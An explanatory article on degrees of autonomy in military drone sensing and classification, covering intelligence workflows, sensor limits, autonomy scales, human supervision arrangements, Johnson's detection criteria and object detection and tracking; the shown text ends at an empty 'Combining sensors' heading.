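# Degrees of autonomy in military drone sensing and classification when operators are not watching continuously

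## What reconnaissance drones do and who watches their sensors

A reconnaissance drone is an unmanned aircraft, vessel or vehicle that armed forces use to gather information, whether or not it carries weapons. Most carry cameras, many carry radar, and a large one can stay over the same district for most of a day. In the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, people on the ground usually got intelligence from these flights by watching the video as it arrived. Software now does parts of that work by searching the picture, finding objects, labeling them ("truck", "fishing boat", "person") and alerting someone. The degree of autonomy in sensing is, roughly, how much of that sequence runs without a person looking. An unarmed aircraft can have a higher degree of it than one that carries missiles.

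### One flight, from tasking to report

American engineers and officers usually divide the work into tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems* (Schaffner, 2016) notes that people once did all five. Tasking is deciding where the drone goes and what it should look for, and collection is the sensing itself. A 2012 study of Air Force video by RAND, a US research institute, defines processing as turning raw data into a usable form, exploitation as analyzing it, and dissemination as delivering the result to whoever needs it. The US Air Force's *AFDP 2-0 Intelligence* adds continuous evaluation and feedback, so what analysts find can change where the aircraft looks next.

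Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, describes a flight from the years when the US Air Force still flew the Predator alongside the larger Reaper. An air operations centre, the headquarters that directs aircraft in a region, issues the task. A launch crew near the runway takes off over a direct radio link, climbs, and passes control by satellite to a second crew in the United States. The second crew's pilot flies the aircraft and its sensor operator works the camera turret. Its mission intelligence coordinator talks to the unit on the ground and warns the other two about weather, terrain and threats. Crews relieve one another in shifts until the launch crew takes back control and lands the aircraft.

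The video meanwhile goes to analysts at a separate ground station, which may be on another continent. According to RAND, the minimum crew there was one analyst who watched the video, a second who sent messages to the pilot, the sensor operator and the supported unit, and a supervisor. The official standard was seven people, but the larger stations usually used three or four. Supervisors also check the analysts' work before it reaches the customer, and Giannetti suggests software could shorten this step. British practice is similar. Forces News describes Royal Air Force Reaper crews in which the sensor operator sits beside the pilot and an intelligence analyst supports them.

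In this arrangement, called continuous watching, a person views the full sensor feed and finds objects unaided. But a drone with enough onboard computing power can analyse its own pictures and, as Popular Science's *The Navy doesn't know what to do with all its drone data* explains, transmit the raw data, the analysed data or both. If it transmits only the analysis, nobody on the ground can check it against the pictures until the drone returns with the recording.

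### What each sensor shows and hides

The US Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet describes a turret with colour and monochrome daylight cameras, an infrared sensor and a shortwave infrared camera. A daylight camera can show colours and markings, but it needs light and fairly clear air. A thermal camera records differences in heat, so it works at night and a running engine stands out. It loses colour and most lettering, and an object at the same temperature as the ground behind it can blend in.

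Both kinds of camera have a narrow view, so they miss whatever happens just outside the frame. Air Force people call this view the "soda straw", and RAND put its coverage at full resolution at tens or hundreds of square metres. DARPA's *Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool (VIRAT)* (2008), a call for proposals from the US military's research agency, gives the resolution of typical drone video as 20 to 30 centimetres of ground per pixel, so a person seen from above is about two pixels across the shoulders. Newer cameras capture more detail, but sun angle, haze, rain, a shaking turret and objects in the way still change the picture from one minute to the next.

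Radar sends out its own radio pulses, so it works in the dark and through cloud. The MQ-9 Reaper carries synthetic aperture radar (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *MQ-9 Reaper*), which combines echoes from successive positions along the flight path into a still image. Another radar mode, the ground moving target indicator, marks moving objects. A crewed aircraft, the E-8 JSTARS, supplied both kinds of radar product over Iraq and Afghanistan, while Predators supplied video (Mitchell Institute, 2022). A moving-target mark shows a vehicle's position and motion but by itself does little to distinguish an ambulance from an army truck, and it disappears when the vehicle parks.

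Wide-area cameras cover more ground than ordinary drone cameras but record fewer frames per second. Gorgon Stare, which the Air Force began to put on Reapers around 2011, covered several square kilometres at two frames a second, compared with 30 for ordinary drone video. ARGUS, a DARPA system with a 1.8-gigapixel camera, was meant to cover more than 100 square kilometres. The full picture was too large to send live, so RAND expected analysts to receive only selected windows from it.

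Voss, a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, notes in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) that imagery cannot show the inside of a building or precisely why people do what they do. Analysts fill those gaps, where they can, from intercepted signals and human sources.

### Why the video outgrew its watchers

During the Cold War, analysts searched still pictures frame by frame for missile silos, hangars and submarine pens. In *DARPA Contract Hints at Advanced Video Spying*, a 2008 Washington Post article copied to the Infowarrior mailing list, John Pike of the research group GlobalSecurity.org contrasts that work with full-motion video, whose subjects include people. Unlike silos, people move between photographs, so someone has to keep watching them.

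By about 2009 US forces were collecting more than 10,000 hours of such video a month over Iraq and Afghanistan. RAND counted up to 192 airmen, including 30 video analysts, for each round-the-clock patrol by Predators or Reapers. Both figures were maximums that allowed for shifts, leave and illness. RAND also cited a projection that wide-area cameras would raise the number of separate views from fewer than 60 to almost 4,000 by 2015. At 30 analysts per view, that would have required 117,000 people, a third of the active-duty Air Force.

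RAND called this a fictitious "scare number" and noted that counting the smaller crews actually on duty would halve it. The number circulated anyway. In *Focusing ISR*, an October 2013 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a senior Air Force official said that the service had about 6,000 analysts and would need over 100,000 by about 2015. The figure is a poor forecast, but it shows that assigning one crew to every picture was unworkable.

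RAND found old evidence against saving staff by giving each analyst more screens. In British experiments of the early 1970s, observers watched staged prison footage for suspicious behaviour. They caught every incident with one screen, 83 to 84 per cent with four or nine, and 64 per cent or fewer with sixteen. Watching one screen for hours is also hard on analysts. *Why America's drone warriors need a yellow Lab named Lily*, a 2014 Christian Science Monitor article, reported above-average rates of post-traumatic stress among them and the worst tooth decay in the Air Force, presumably from the sugary, caffeinated drinks that kept them awake.

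The shortage continued after those wars. *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021) found that analysts were still often occupied with routine tasks. An officer's 2023 thesis, summarised by Air University, describes Reaper flights of more than 20 hours that produced video faster than people could work through it.

### VIRAT: searchable video and automatic alerts

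DARPA's VIRAT programme of 2008 was an early attempt to change the arrangement through alert-driven review, in which a person looks only when the software raises a flag, or alert. An analyst would choose a kind of event, such as a car making a U-turn, and do other work until the software flagged one. The analyst could also search an archive for earlier U-turns. At the time, analysts had to fast-forward through recordings to do this, and DARPA wrote that very few archived videos were ever watched again. The events DARPA wanted the software to detect included digging, loitering, limping, unloading a vehicle and forming a convoy.

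A system of this kind can miss an event it should flag, or raise a false alarm by flagging something else. DARPA set limits for both errors. It measured misses through the probability of detection, also called recall, which is the share of the sought events that the software flags. It counted false alarms per hour for each video stream and each kind of event.

| Goal for live video | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
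|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sought events flagged | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| False alarms per hour, per stream, for each kind of event | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Alerts running at once on a stream | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| False alarms per hour, per stream, if every alert reaches its limit | 12 | 18 | 10 |

The last row multiplies the two above it. Although the permitted false-alarm rate for each kind of event falls to a sixth of its starting value, an analyst running the full set of alerts could still face a false alarm every six minutes, compared with every five at the start. The share of flags worth opening also depends on how often the event occurs. If it happens once a day, two false alarms an hour produce 48 wrong flags for one right one.

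It is not publicly known how close VIRAT came to these goals. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's VIRAT* records that three companies won first-phase contracts in 2008 and that one of them, the software firm Kitware, won the second phase in August 2010, with its two former rivals on its team. The Register's *DARPA says surveillance vid-search tool is ready for use* (2011) reported a third phase to build the software into existing military video systems, and doubted that its accuracy would become public soon. Kitware (2013) then announced Air Force funding to combine VIRAT's functions with an experimental set of analysts' tools. Continued funding doesn't show how well VIRAT worked, because a military customer can have good reasons to fund something only moderately effective. RAND judged in 2012 that automatic recognition was not yet ready to take over the watching. Cordova, Millard and colleagues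 (2013), in *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, advised the Air Force to use software to direct analysts to significant frames, and to concentrate on specific targets and surroundings.

### What a trained detector does

VIRAT concentrated on activities. Much of the later work, including Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to apply artificial intelligence to drone video, relies on trained detectors that find and label objects. To make a detector, people go through thousands of images, draw a box around each truck and label it "truck". A training program then adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until its boxes and labels closely match the human ones. The finished detector draws boxes on new frames and gives each one a label and a confidence score. Someone sets the score above which an object is flagged. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but increases false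 alarms.

The detector relies on patterns in its training images. It may give a low score to a truck that is under a tarpaulin or filmed from an angle missing from those images, and a high score to a shed with a truck-like shadow. It also detects only the kinds of things its makers chose. Schaffner contrasts asking whether there is a vehicle at a place with asking what is going on there, and argues that only narrow questions of the first sort suit automation. Software has advanced a great deal since 2016, but this limit still applies to a detector with a fixed list of labels, which will not flag a burning field if fire is not on the list.

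A reviewer examines each flag and can reject false alarms. But when nobody is watching the full feed, a miss goes unnoticed unless someone later goes back through the recording.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in an automatic system. With a human in the loop, the system stops until a person takes positive action. With a human on the loop, it proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it proceeds and nobody can intervene. The phrases are common in debates about weapons, and Schaffner takes them from a 2015 paper by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. Its examples of systems with a human on the loop are defences against missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.

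Scharre and Horowitz apply phrases such as "human in the loop" to separate functions of a system, and the same should be done for drones. On a single flight, software may search and label on its own, a reviewer may have to confirm each flag before it is passed on, and a commander may have to approve any attack. "Human in the loop" describes only the last two functions. The reviewer has no say over video in which the software flagged nothing. Formal scales of autonomy are meant to record such differences in finer steps.

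### Three meanings of "identify"

People who discuss drones use "identify" to mean at least three different things. One is classification, which means recognising an object's type or model. Voss gives a typical difficulty, which is telling whether an image shows a missile support vehicle or a large civilian van. A sharper picture or an intercepted radar signal from the same spot may settle the question.

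Another task is recognising a particular named person, which requires something to compare with, such as a stored record of that person's face or walk. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, opened a programme for this, the *Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR) Program*. VIRAT had excluded all biometrics, including face and gait recognition.

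Judging someone to be a combatant is a separate step, called a status judgement. This is a conclusion that a person or object may lawfully be attacked, and it depends on role, conduct or use as well as appearance. Voss describes commanders who say they are "reasonably certain" as making a legal identification. An analyst can know exactly who a man is and still be wrong about whether he fights, while soldiers facing uniformed enemy troops can usually recognise them as combatants without knowing their names.

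Military usage blurs these meanings further. The British National Audit Office's *Combat Identification* (2002) uses the term to mean telling friend from foe, chiefly so that troops do not fire on their own side. The National Research Council's *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005) treats telling enemy combatants from noncombatants as a more specific problem, since someone who is not a friend may well be a civilian. Yet MOS Roadmap's *1U051*, an unofficial careers page, says a sensor operator's duties include using radar and video to tell "valid and invalid targets" apart, which implies that a target's validity can be seen. Clausen writes that analysts can distinguish a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun, but gives no error rate. Even an analyst who never confused the two would not know whether the man was an insurgent, a policeman or a farmer guarding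 his sheep.

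## How degrees of autonomy are defined

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from work on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control these vehicles, their sensors and their mechanical arms in tasks including underwater search. It divided the range from fully manual to fully automatic systems into ten steps, which later writers have reworded. The version below comes from the American Bureau of Shipping, which certifies ships, and appears in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020).

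| Step | What the computer does | The Bureau's group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | Manual |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | Smart |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Smart |
| 4 | Suggests one | Smart |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Smart |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | Semi-autonomy |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Semi-autonomy |
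| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Autonomy |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for it | Autonomy |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Autonomy |

The ladder works best when applied to one decision at a time, such as whether to turn a camera towards a boat. The biggest change is between steps 5 and 6. If the operator does nothing, the camera stays still at step 5 but turns at step 6. At steps 7 to 9 the computer acts alone, and the steps differ only in what the operator hears about it. The steps don't measure how hard the task is or how often the computer gets it right, so an accurate detector and an inaccurate one can be at the same step.

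The Bureau describes steps 6 and 7 as having a human in the loop, but the human at step 6 is on the loop by Scharre and Horowitz's definitions. Two engineers can therefore agree that a drone has a human in the loop but disagree about whether the drone waits for that person before acting.

### A separate grade for each function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A single system can automate each function to a different degree, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. On a reconnaissance drone, acquiring information covers flying the route and pointing the sensor, while analysis covers detection and classification.

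The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate. The main criterion is how automation affects the performance of the people who remain, because automation changes their work and can give them new things to coordinate. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary criteria.

Bureau Veritas, another company that certifies ships, published a scale in 2019, reproduced by the National Academies, that uses the same four functions. At degree A1, software acquires and analyses the information while a person decides and acts, which is roughly how a reconnaissance drone with a good detector works. At the two highest degrees, A3 and A4, software performs all four functions, but people are always told of its decisions at A3 and only in an emergency at A4. A scale based on the four functions therefore also needs to record what people are told.

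### ALFUS: the mission, the surroundings and the operator

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together engineers from more than 20 civilian and military government organisations to agree on how to describe autonomy. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the resulting model, which has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from humans. The group first called its central idea "levels of autonomy" and later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability".

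The terminology volume of NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) uses "level of autonomy" for the human-independence axis alone. For sensing, this means that the level does not show how difficult the task or the surroundings are. A drone that finds a lone freighter on a calm sea can be as independent of its operators as one that finds a particular type of small boat in a crowded harbour at dusk, but the second task is much harder. The level also leaves out accuracy, since Huang and colleagues treat a system's performance as a "hidden" fourth axis.

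NIST calls a system fully autonomous if it accomplishes its assigned mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention and while adapting to conditions. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how its mission is worded. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by outside advisers to the Pentagon, describes Navy underwater vehicles that gathered data on their own, but whose data was processed only after they were recovered. Such a vehicle can be close to fully autonomous if its mission is to survey a stretch of seabed and return, but not if its mission is to find mines, because it collects the data without identifying any mines in it.

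JAPCC, a NATO centre for the study of air power, applied the three axes to a medium-altitude surveillance drone. It rated the drone's autonomy fairly low, because the mission is complex and the aircraft flies slowly, at heights that many air defences can reach. It expected a future hypersonic missile to have more autonomy, since a smart autopilot could handle its simpler mission. This ranking is a reasonable measure of independence but a poor guide to how much judgement a machine exercises. Today's cruise missiles, which JAPCC considers similar to the hypersonic missile, fly to targets that people picked before launch.

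### The case against numbered levels

The Defense Science Board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and advised the department to abandon the levels. In its view, Sheridan had provided terms for describing how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given moment, and others had turned them into a development plan in which each vehicle has one level and each level is a harder stage than the last.

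Real missions don't fit such a plan because several functions run at once, and the division of labour can differ for each and change during the flight. A drone may hold its course by itself while a person studies every frame of its video, so no single number describes both. The board also thought that levels led designers to concentrate on the machine and neglect the displays that let operators check what it was doing. When conditions changed, the armed forces then had to add people to make up for what the design lacked.

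The board also gave a weaker reason, that talk of levels fed commanders' fears of machines acting without control. The board wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy, and those fears were an obstacle. They may be a good reason to choose different words in a briefing, but they don't affect whether levels describe drones accurately.

In place of levels, the board proposed looking at a design in three ways:

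- By the people involved, from the operator of the vehicle and its sensors, through the team leader, to the mission commander. Each makes different decisions, and software can help with any of them.
- By the phase of the mission, since planning, searching and landing may call for different divisions of work.
- By what the design gives up. The board listed five trade-offs: top performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones, efficiency against thoroughness, central against distributed control, close views against wide ones, and short-term against long-term goals.

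The trade-offs are the most useful part for sensing. A camera that zooms in on one boat loses sight of the rest of the bay. A detector tuned closely to common fishing boats may do worse on an unusual one. The board's own examples concern the Predator, and planners could not have foreseen any of them from a level of autonomy assigned to the aircraft. The Predator's growing output of data required 30 per cent more analysts, while only 5 per cent of that data reached soldiers on foot. Planners had expected to fly 20 round-the-clock patrols at a time and then faced demand for 85. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support one patrol.

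The board's framework also has a drawback. It produces no score, so it is more useful for designing a drone than for comparing two. The board called the framework a candidate for others to refine, and said that designers still needed a formal measure of brittleness, a system's tendency to fail when conditions change.

Small army drones often needed two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch the raw video, sometimes for hours. The board suggested that a soldier could instead name a class of objects and an area to search. Software would plan the flight and alert the soldier when it found something, so one part-time operator could handle several drones. In 2012 the board believed that ordinary laptops already had enough computing power for this. But a detector flags only what is on its list, and a soldier watching the video might have noticed something else. In the board's terms, the change trades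 some thoroughness for efficiency.

### The British spectrum and its modes

The UK Government set out five levels of autonomy in its 2022 Defence AI Strategy: human operated, operator assistance, task autonomy (the system carries out pre-set tasks that an operator starts), conditional autonomy (the operator selects an action, and the system performs it under supervision in specified conditions) and highly autonomous (the system makes its own decisions within goals that people define).

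The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's briefing *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) says that a single system may have several modes for different circumstances, each needing a different amount of human input, and that only some of its functions may be automatic. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* quotes the committee's similar conclusion about weapons, that autonomy lies on a spectrum and can be present in some critical functions and absent from others. The committee wanted an official definition of autonomous weapons to reflect this, though such legal definitions concern the use of force rather than sensing.

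The International Maritime Organization's four degrees of autonomy allow a ship to change degree during a voyage, and a British industry code accepts that different functions on one vessel may be under different levels of control. A patrol drone could therefore have task autonomy in following its route and operator assistance in spotting boats, while the choice of what to do about a boat remains human operated. If its radio link fails, the drone may have to switch to another mode until the link returns.

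### Four ways of supervising a sensor

All these schemes can describe who finds the boat, but none directly records how much of the sensor's picture a person sees, or when. The following four arrangements do, and they form an unofficial working scale for comparing reconnaissance drones.

The scale has four levels, starting with continuous watching. The second is cued watching, in which a person still views the full feed but software marks objects on it. The third is alert-driven review. The fourth is review after the flight, in which a person sees the results only once the drone has returned or reconnected.

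People see less during the flight at each step down this scale, but they can see more afterwards. An analyst who watches the whole recording the next morning may find a boat that a reviewer relying on alerts never saw, although by then it may be too late to do much about it.

An unarmed drone, for example, might patrol a stretch of coast, looking for small boats heading to a naval harbour. A duty officer ashore can send a crewed patrol boat to meet one, but software never chooses the response.

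| Function | Continuous watching | Cued watching | Alert-driven review | Review after the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Autopilot flies the route; an operator points the camera | Autopilot flies the route; the camera sweeps by itself unless the operator takes over | Aircraft flies and sweeps by itself; a reviewer can ask for a second look | Aircraft flies and sweeps by itself, with no link to shore |
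| Analysing it | A watcher finds the boats and names their type | Software marks and labels boats; a watcher checks the marks and looks for others | Software searches and labels; a reviewer checks only the flags | Software searches and labels; an analyst later checks the flags, the recording or both |
| Choosing an action | Duty officer decides whether to send the patrol boat | Duty officer decides | Duty officer decides | Duty officer decides, hours later |
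| Carrying it out | Patrol boat's crew | Patrol boat's crew | Patrol boat's crew | Patrol boat's crew, if there is still something to meet |

From the first column to the third, analysis goes from manual to almost entirely automatic, but the duty officer chooses the action throughout. This combination of automated analysis and human decision is also common outside examples of this kind. Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context* describes military software that nominates targets for people to approve. It also reports that Ukraine uses AI to process more than 50,000 raw video feeds from the front each month, creating a picture of the battlefield that informs decisions about targets.

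The four-function approach also leaves out a difference that the table shows. On the Bureau Veritas scale, the last three columns would all rank as A1, because software acquires and analyses the information and people decide and act. But in cued watching someone may notice a boat that the software missed, whereas in alert-driven review nobody is looking.

### Who can step in, how fast and with what information

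Critics usually object to giving a drone a single level of autonomy because the number does not show who can intervene, how quickly, or what they know when they do. We can check this using the patrol example. A boat that appears ten nautical miles from the harbour and approaches at 20 knots will arrive in half an hour.

A watcher looking at the right part of the screen can warn the duty officer almost at once. If a flag waits five minutes for a reviewer, 25 minutes remain before the boat reaches the harbour. If the drone has no link and lands three hours later, nobody hears of the boat until two and a half hours after it gets there. The officer has the same formal authority in every case, but in the last one can only investigate. Both automated arrangements are A1, so the objection is right about speed.

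The people involved also have different information. A watcher may have followed the boat for ten minutes and seen it leave a group of fishing vessels. A reviewer may receive one cropped picture, a label and a confidence score. The officer may hear only "small boat, heading north". If someone can stop an action but cannot see why the software proposed it, their approval is a weaker check than the word suggests.

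Who can intervene depends on the decision, so Sheridan and Verplank's ladder is helpful when applied to one decision at a time. The decision to send the patrol boat is at step 1, since the computer offers the officer no advice about it. The decision whether to show a person a piece of video is at step 8 in alert-driven review, because the software makes it thousands of times an hour and people learn what was left out only if they go back to the recording. If the drone transmits its flags and erases the rest, there is no recording to go back to, and the filtering is effectively at step 10, even though the decision to send the boat on the same flight is still at step 1.

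So the objection holds against assigning one level to the whole drone. It is much weaker against a level assigned to one named decision, because the officer can at least learn from it whether the machine will wait. But even that level doesn't specify how long. Step 6 gives a person a chance to veto, whether the veto window is ten minutes or ten seconds.

The four supervision arrangements have a similar weakness, in that they do not specify how much time or information the reviewer has. "Alert-driven review" can mean a reviewer with ten minutes and the full recording, or one with 20 seconds and a thumbnail. A rule that a person must approve each target can apply to someone handling five targets an hour or five a minute. According to Defence Connect, the US military's Maven Smart System reportedly allowed a much faster pace of operations in the Iran campaign of early 2026, which added to a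 debate about whether people can still supervise effectively at such speed.

A useful description of a patrol specifies the review arrangement, how much time a reviewer has, what the reviewer can open, and whether the system keeps unflagged video. It should also cover a lost link. If the aircraft passes behind a headland and its signal drops, alert-driven review becomes review after the flight without anyone choosing it. Unless the display shows that the link is down, the duty officer may assume that the lack of alerts means the sea is empty.

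## From sensor image to object label

Whether a person or a program can label an object depends first on how much detail the sensor captures across it. In 1958 John Johnson of the US Army's night-vision laboratory measured how much detail people need. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004) describes his method. Observers looked through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light, at scale models of military vehicles and at charts of parallel bars. Johnson noted the finest bars they could make out and calculated how many cycles, each consisting of one bar and the gap beside it, would fit across the vehicle.

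### How much detail people need

*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists Johnson's thresholds. Each is the number of cycles that gives a group of observers a 50 per cent chance of success. The last column applies them to a vehicle 2.3 metres high and a sensor that resolves 5 cycles per milliradian. A milliradian is the angle that one metre spans at one kilometre.

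| Task | Cycles across the object | What the observer can tell | Greatest range for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | Something of military interest is there | 11.5 km |
| Orientation | 1.4 | Which way it is facing | 8.2 km |
| Recognition | 4.0 | Its class, such as truck or tank | 2.9 km |
| Identification | 6.4 | The model of tank | 1.8 km |

Recognition and identification are both forms of classification, one coarse and one fine.

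The ranges follow from a formula given by Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers (2001), in *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems*:

cycles across the object = resolvable cycles per milliradian × object size in metres ÷ range in kilometres

The size is usually the object's smallest dimension, such as height for a vehicle or width for a person. At 3 kilometres, the vehicle gets 5 × 2.3 ÷ 3, or about 3.8 cycles, just short of the threshold for recognition. A person 0.5 metres wide gets about 0.8, which is below the threshold for detection. The drone would have to come within 2.5 kilometres for observers to have an even chance of detecting the person, and within about 600 metres for an even chance of telling the person from, say, a large animal.

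Below a threshold, the chance of success falls but doesn't reach zero. For an observer with unlimited time, a formula that grew out of a 1974 paper by Johnson and a colleague, Lawson, gives the chance as r^E ÷ (1 + r^E), where r is the number of cycles available divided by the number needed for a 50 per cent chance, and E is 2.7 + 0.7r. The result for the person at 3 kilometres is about 35 per cent. Observers would almost certainly detect the vehicle, but they would recognise it 46 per cent of the time and identify it 17 per cent.

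These figures assume an average background. Johnson's original paper ignored clutter, the surrounding objects and textures that can distract an observer from the target. In 1983, Schmieder and Weathersby found that detection needed 0.5 cycles in a scene with little clutter but 2.5 in a very cluttered one. With those values, the formula gives an 88 per cent chance of detecting the same person with the same sensor at the same range in the plain scene, and a 4 per cent chance in the cluttered one.

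An object's apparent shape also depends on the viewing angle. In one study of warships, the same ship could look almost as tall as it was wide from one position and nearly 15 times wider than tall from another. Observers also differ in how well they recognise what they see. In a 1969 experiment on recognising letters and symbols, individual scores ranged from 50 to 97 per cent.

### Why the US Army replaced Johnson's criteria

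Johnson's method rates a sensor by one number, the finest bars a person can see through it. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs explain that this works only when a sensor that resolves finer bars also shows coarser details with better contrast, which was often true of the equipment of Johnson's day. In a digital camera, however, the finest visible bars depend largely on how closely the camera samples the scene. Software can also sharpen edges and make a picture easier to read without changing the finest visible bars, and Johnson's method doesn't account for this improvement. It also overestimates performance when the picture is noisy.

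Their replacement, the targeting task performance metric, uses the whole range of detail from coarse to fine. At each level of detail, it divides the object's contrast with its background by the faintest contrast a person could see through that camera and display. It then adds the square roots of these ratios over every level where the object is visible. Multiplying the total by the object's size and dividing by its range gives a new count of cycles. A formula much like the earlier one then converts this count into a probability.

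*Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization* (2024) fitted this metric to a test in which 11 people searched 150 images for communication towers and similar structures. A 50 per cent chance of detection required 5.5 of the new cycles in near-infrared images and 6.7 in thermal ones. Telephone poles and lamp posts confused people, who missed some towers that were large and clear enough for the model to predict almost certain success.

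Both methods predict how well people do at a screen, and they deal mainly with missed targets. The tower test did not count false alarms. Ratches and colleagues note that the laboratory told its observers to respond only when they were very confident, which kept false alarms rare by design. The range at which people detect half the vehicles is therefore a poor guide to how many bushes a less cautious observer would report as vehicles.

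The thresholds also don't carry over to software. Weber (2005), in *Comparison of human observer and algorithmic target detection*, gave the same thermal images of open country to people and to a program. The program found most of the targets people found, but it raised many more false alarms, and its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. The 2024 tower study suggests that software can now outperform people at long range in thermal images. However, the comparison relies on a detector that the same researchers had trained earlier on limited data, so this is more a reasonable hypothesis than a settled result.

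### Finding an object and cutting it out

Most systems first search each frame for possible objects of interest. To find a warm object on cool water, a program can simply look for the brightest pixel in a thermal image, though noise or sun glint can cause a false alarm. *Detection*, a Norwegian defence study by Rheenen, instead looked for the hottest block of neighbouring pixels in recordings of a small vessel sailing away. Averaging over a block smooths out the noise, but a block larger than the vessel also takes in cold water. The distance at which the program could find the vessel therefore rose with block size at first and then fell.

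Identifying objects in a busy street requires a trained detector, which passes the frame through many layers of calculation. Each stage summarises a larger patch of the picture, so later stages can respond to a whole truck instead of an edge or a corner, but they lose fine detail. *HDMamba-YOLO* (2026), a detector for small objects in drone images, takes a picture of 640 by 640 pixels and reduces it to grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. A truck 200 pixels long spans 25 cells of the finest grid, while one 16 pixels long spans two. On the coarsest grid, the smaller truck fills half the length of a single cell, which also covers some of the road and hedge around it. Shrinking the original frame to fit the detector removes more detail. If the camera recorded 1,920 pixels across, a truck that was 48 pixels long is 16 pixels long when it reaches the detector.

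Many detectors draw the box and choose the label in one pass. Others use two networks. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes their two-network design for a submarine's periscope camera, but the same steps would work on a drone. One network finds vessels and cuts each out as a small picture. A separate network, trained on the 20 best-represented classes in a reference collection of ship photographs, classifies each cut-out. Engineers can train each network for one task, but the classifier cannot label a ship that the detector missed.

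### Choosing the label

The designers tested their classifier on a photograph of a whaling boat, a type probably missing from its training data. It gave 28 per cent confidence to "training ship", which they count as roughly civilian, and 20 per cent to "patrol boat", a military class. To find out why, they used a method that covers random parts of the picture and records how the scores change. The harpoon on the bow had raised the military score, and the rigging the civilian one.

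In the designers' scenario, an officer zooms in, recognises the harpoon and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat. The software helped by showing that its two leading answers were close. If it had displayed only the top label, the officer would have seen "training ship". But the explanation only helps a viewer who knows what a whaling harpoon looks like. The designers also chose this single photograph to illustrate their idea, so it is not evidence of how often such explanations settle a doubtful case.

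### Linking detections into a track

A drone camera produces many frames a second, and a detector on its own processes each one separately. Tracking software links boxes from successive frames that probably contain the same object, using their position, speed and sometimes appearance. The resulting track records where the object has been. A truck's track can continue through a few frames in which the detector missed the truck, and a reviewer can receive one flag for the truck instead of hundreds.

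The drone's own movement complicates this, because it makes every house and tree slide across the picture. *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection* (2026) matches points between frames to estimate how the camera moved, then uses the remaining movement to help locate small objects. But it scores detection one frame at a time, so its results don't show whether software could follow a particular car through traffic.

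When two similar vehicles pass close together or go under the same bridge, the software may swap their tracks. This is a serious error because the record then connects one driver to places the other visited. Frame-by-frame accuracy does not measure it, since each vehicle can still be correctly boxed and labeled "car".

### Why wide-area cameras give movement and coarse classes

Wide-area cameras capture few pixels per object. If a camera with 1.8 billion pixels, like DARPA's ARGUS, covers 100 square kilometres, each pixel covers a square about 24 centimetres across. A car is then roughly 19 pixels long and 8 wide, and a person seen from above is about two pixels across the shoulders. Recording one cycle takes at least two pixels, so at most four cycles fit across the car's width and one across the person's shoulders. Four cycles may be enough to tell a car from a lorry on a clear day, but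 not to tell one make of car from another.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB therefore recommend finding objects in such imagery by their motion. After software aligns successive frames, anything that moved stands out from the ground. The software can locate moving objects reliably but can classify them only tentatively, mostly by size. Low frame rates also make tracking harder. At two frames a second, the rate of the Gorgon Stare system, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 7 metres between frames. That is more than its own length, so in dense traffic its new position may be closer to another car's previous position than to its own.

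The white paper's second scenario, in which a wide-area camera watches a military camp, shows what the software's labels can leave unknown. The software marks one track as a fast vehicle and several others as a group approaching on foot. It labels the group as people with high confidence, but gives similar scores to "playing" and "running", and a somewhat lower one to "digging". An officer turns two close-up cameras towards them and finds children playing. The vehicle is a truck carrying armed people. The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of accuracy, but the division of work is sensible, with the wide-area camera finding movement and the close-up cameras supplying the detail for a label.

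### Combining sensors

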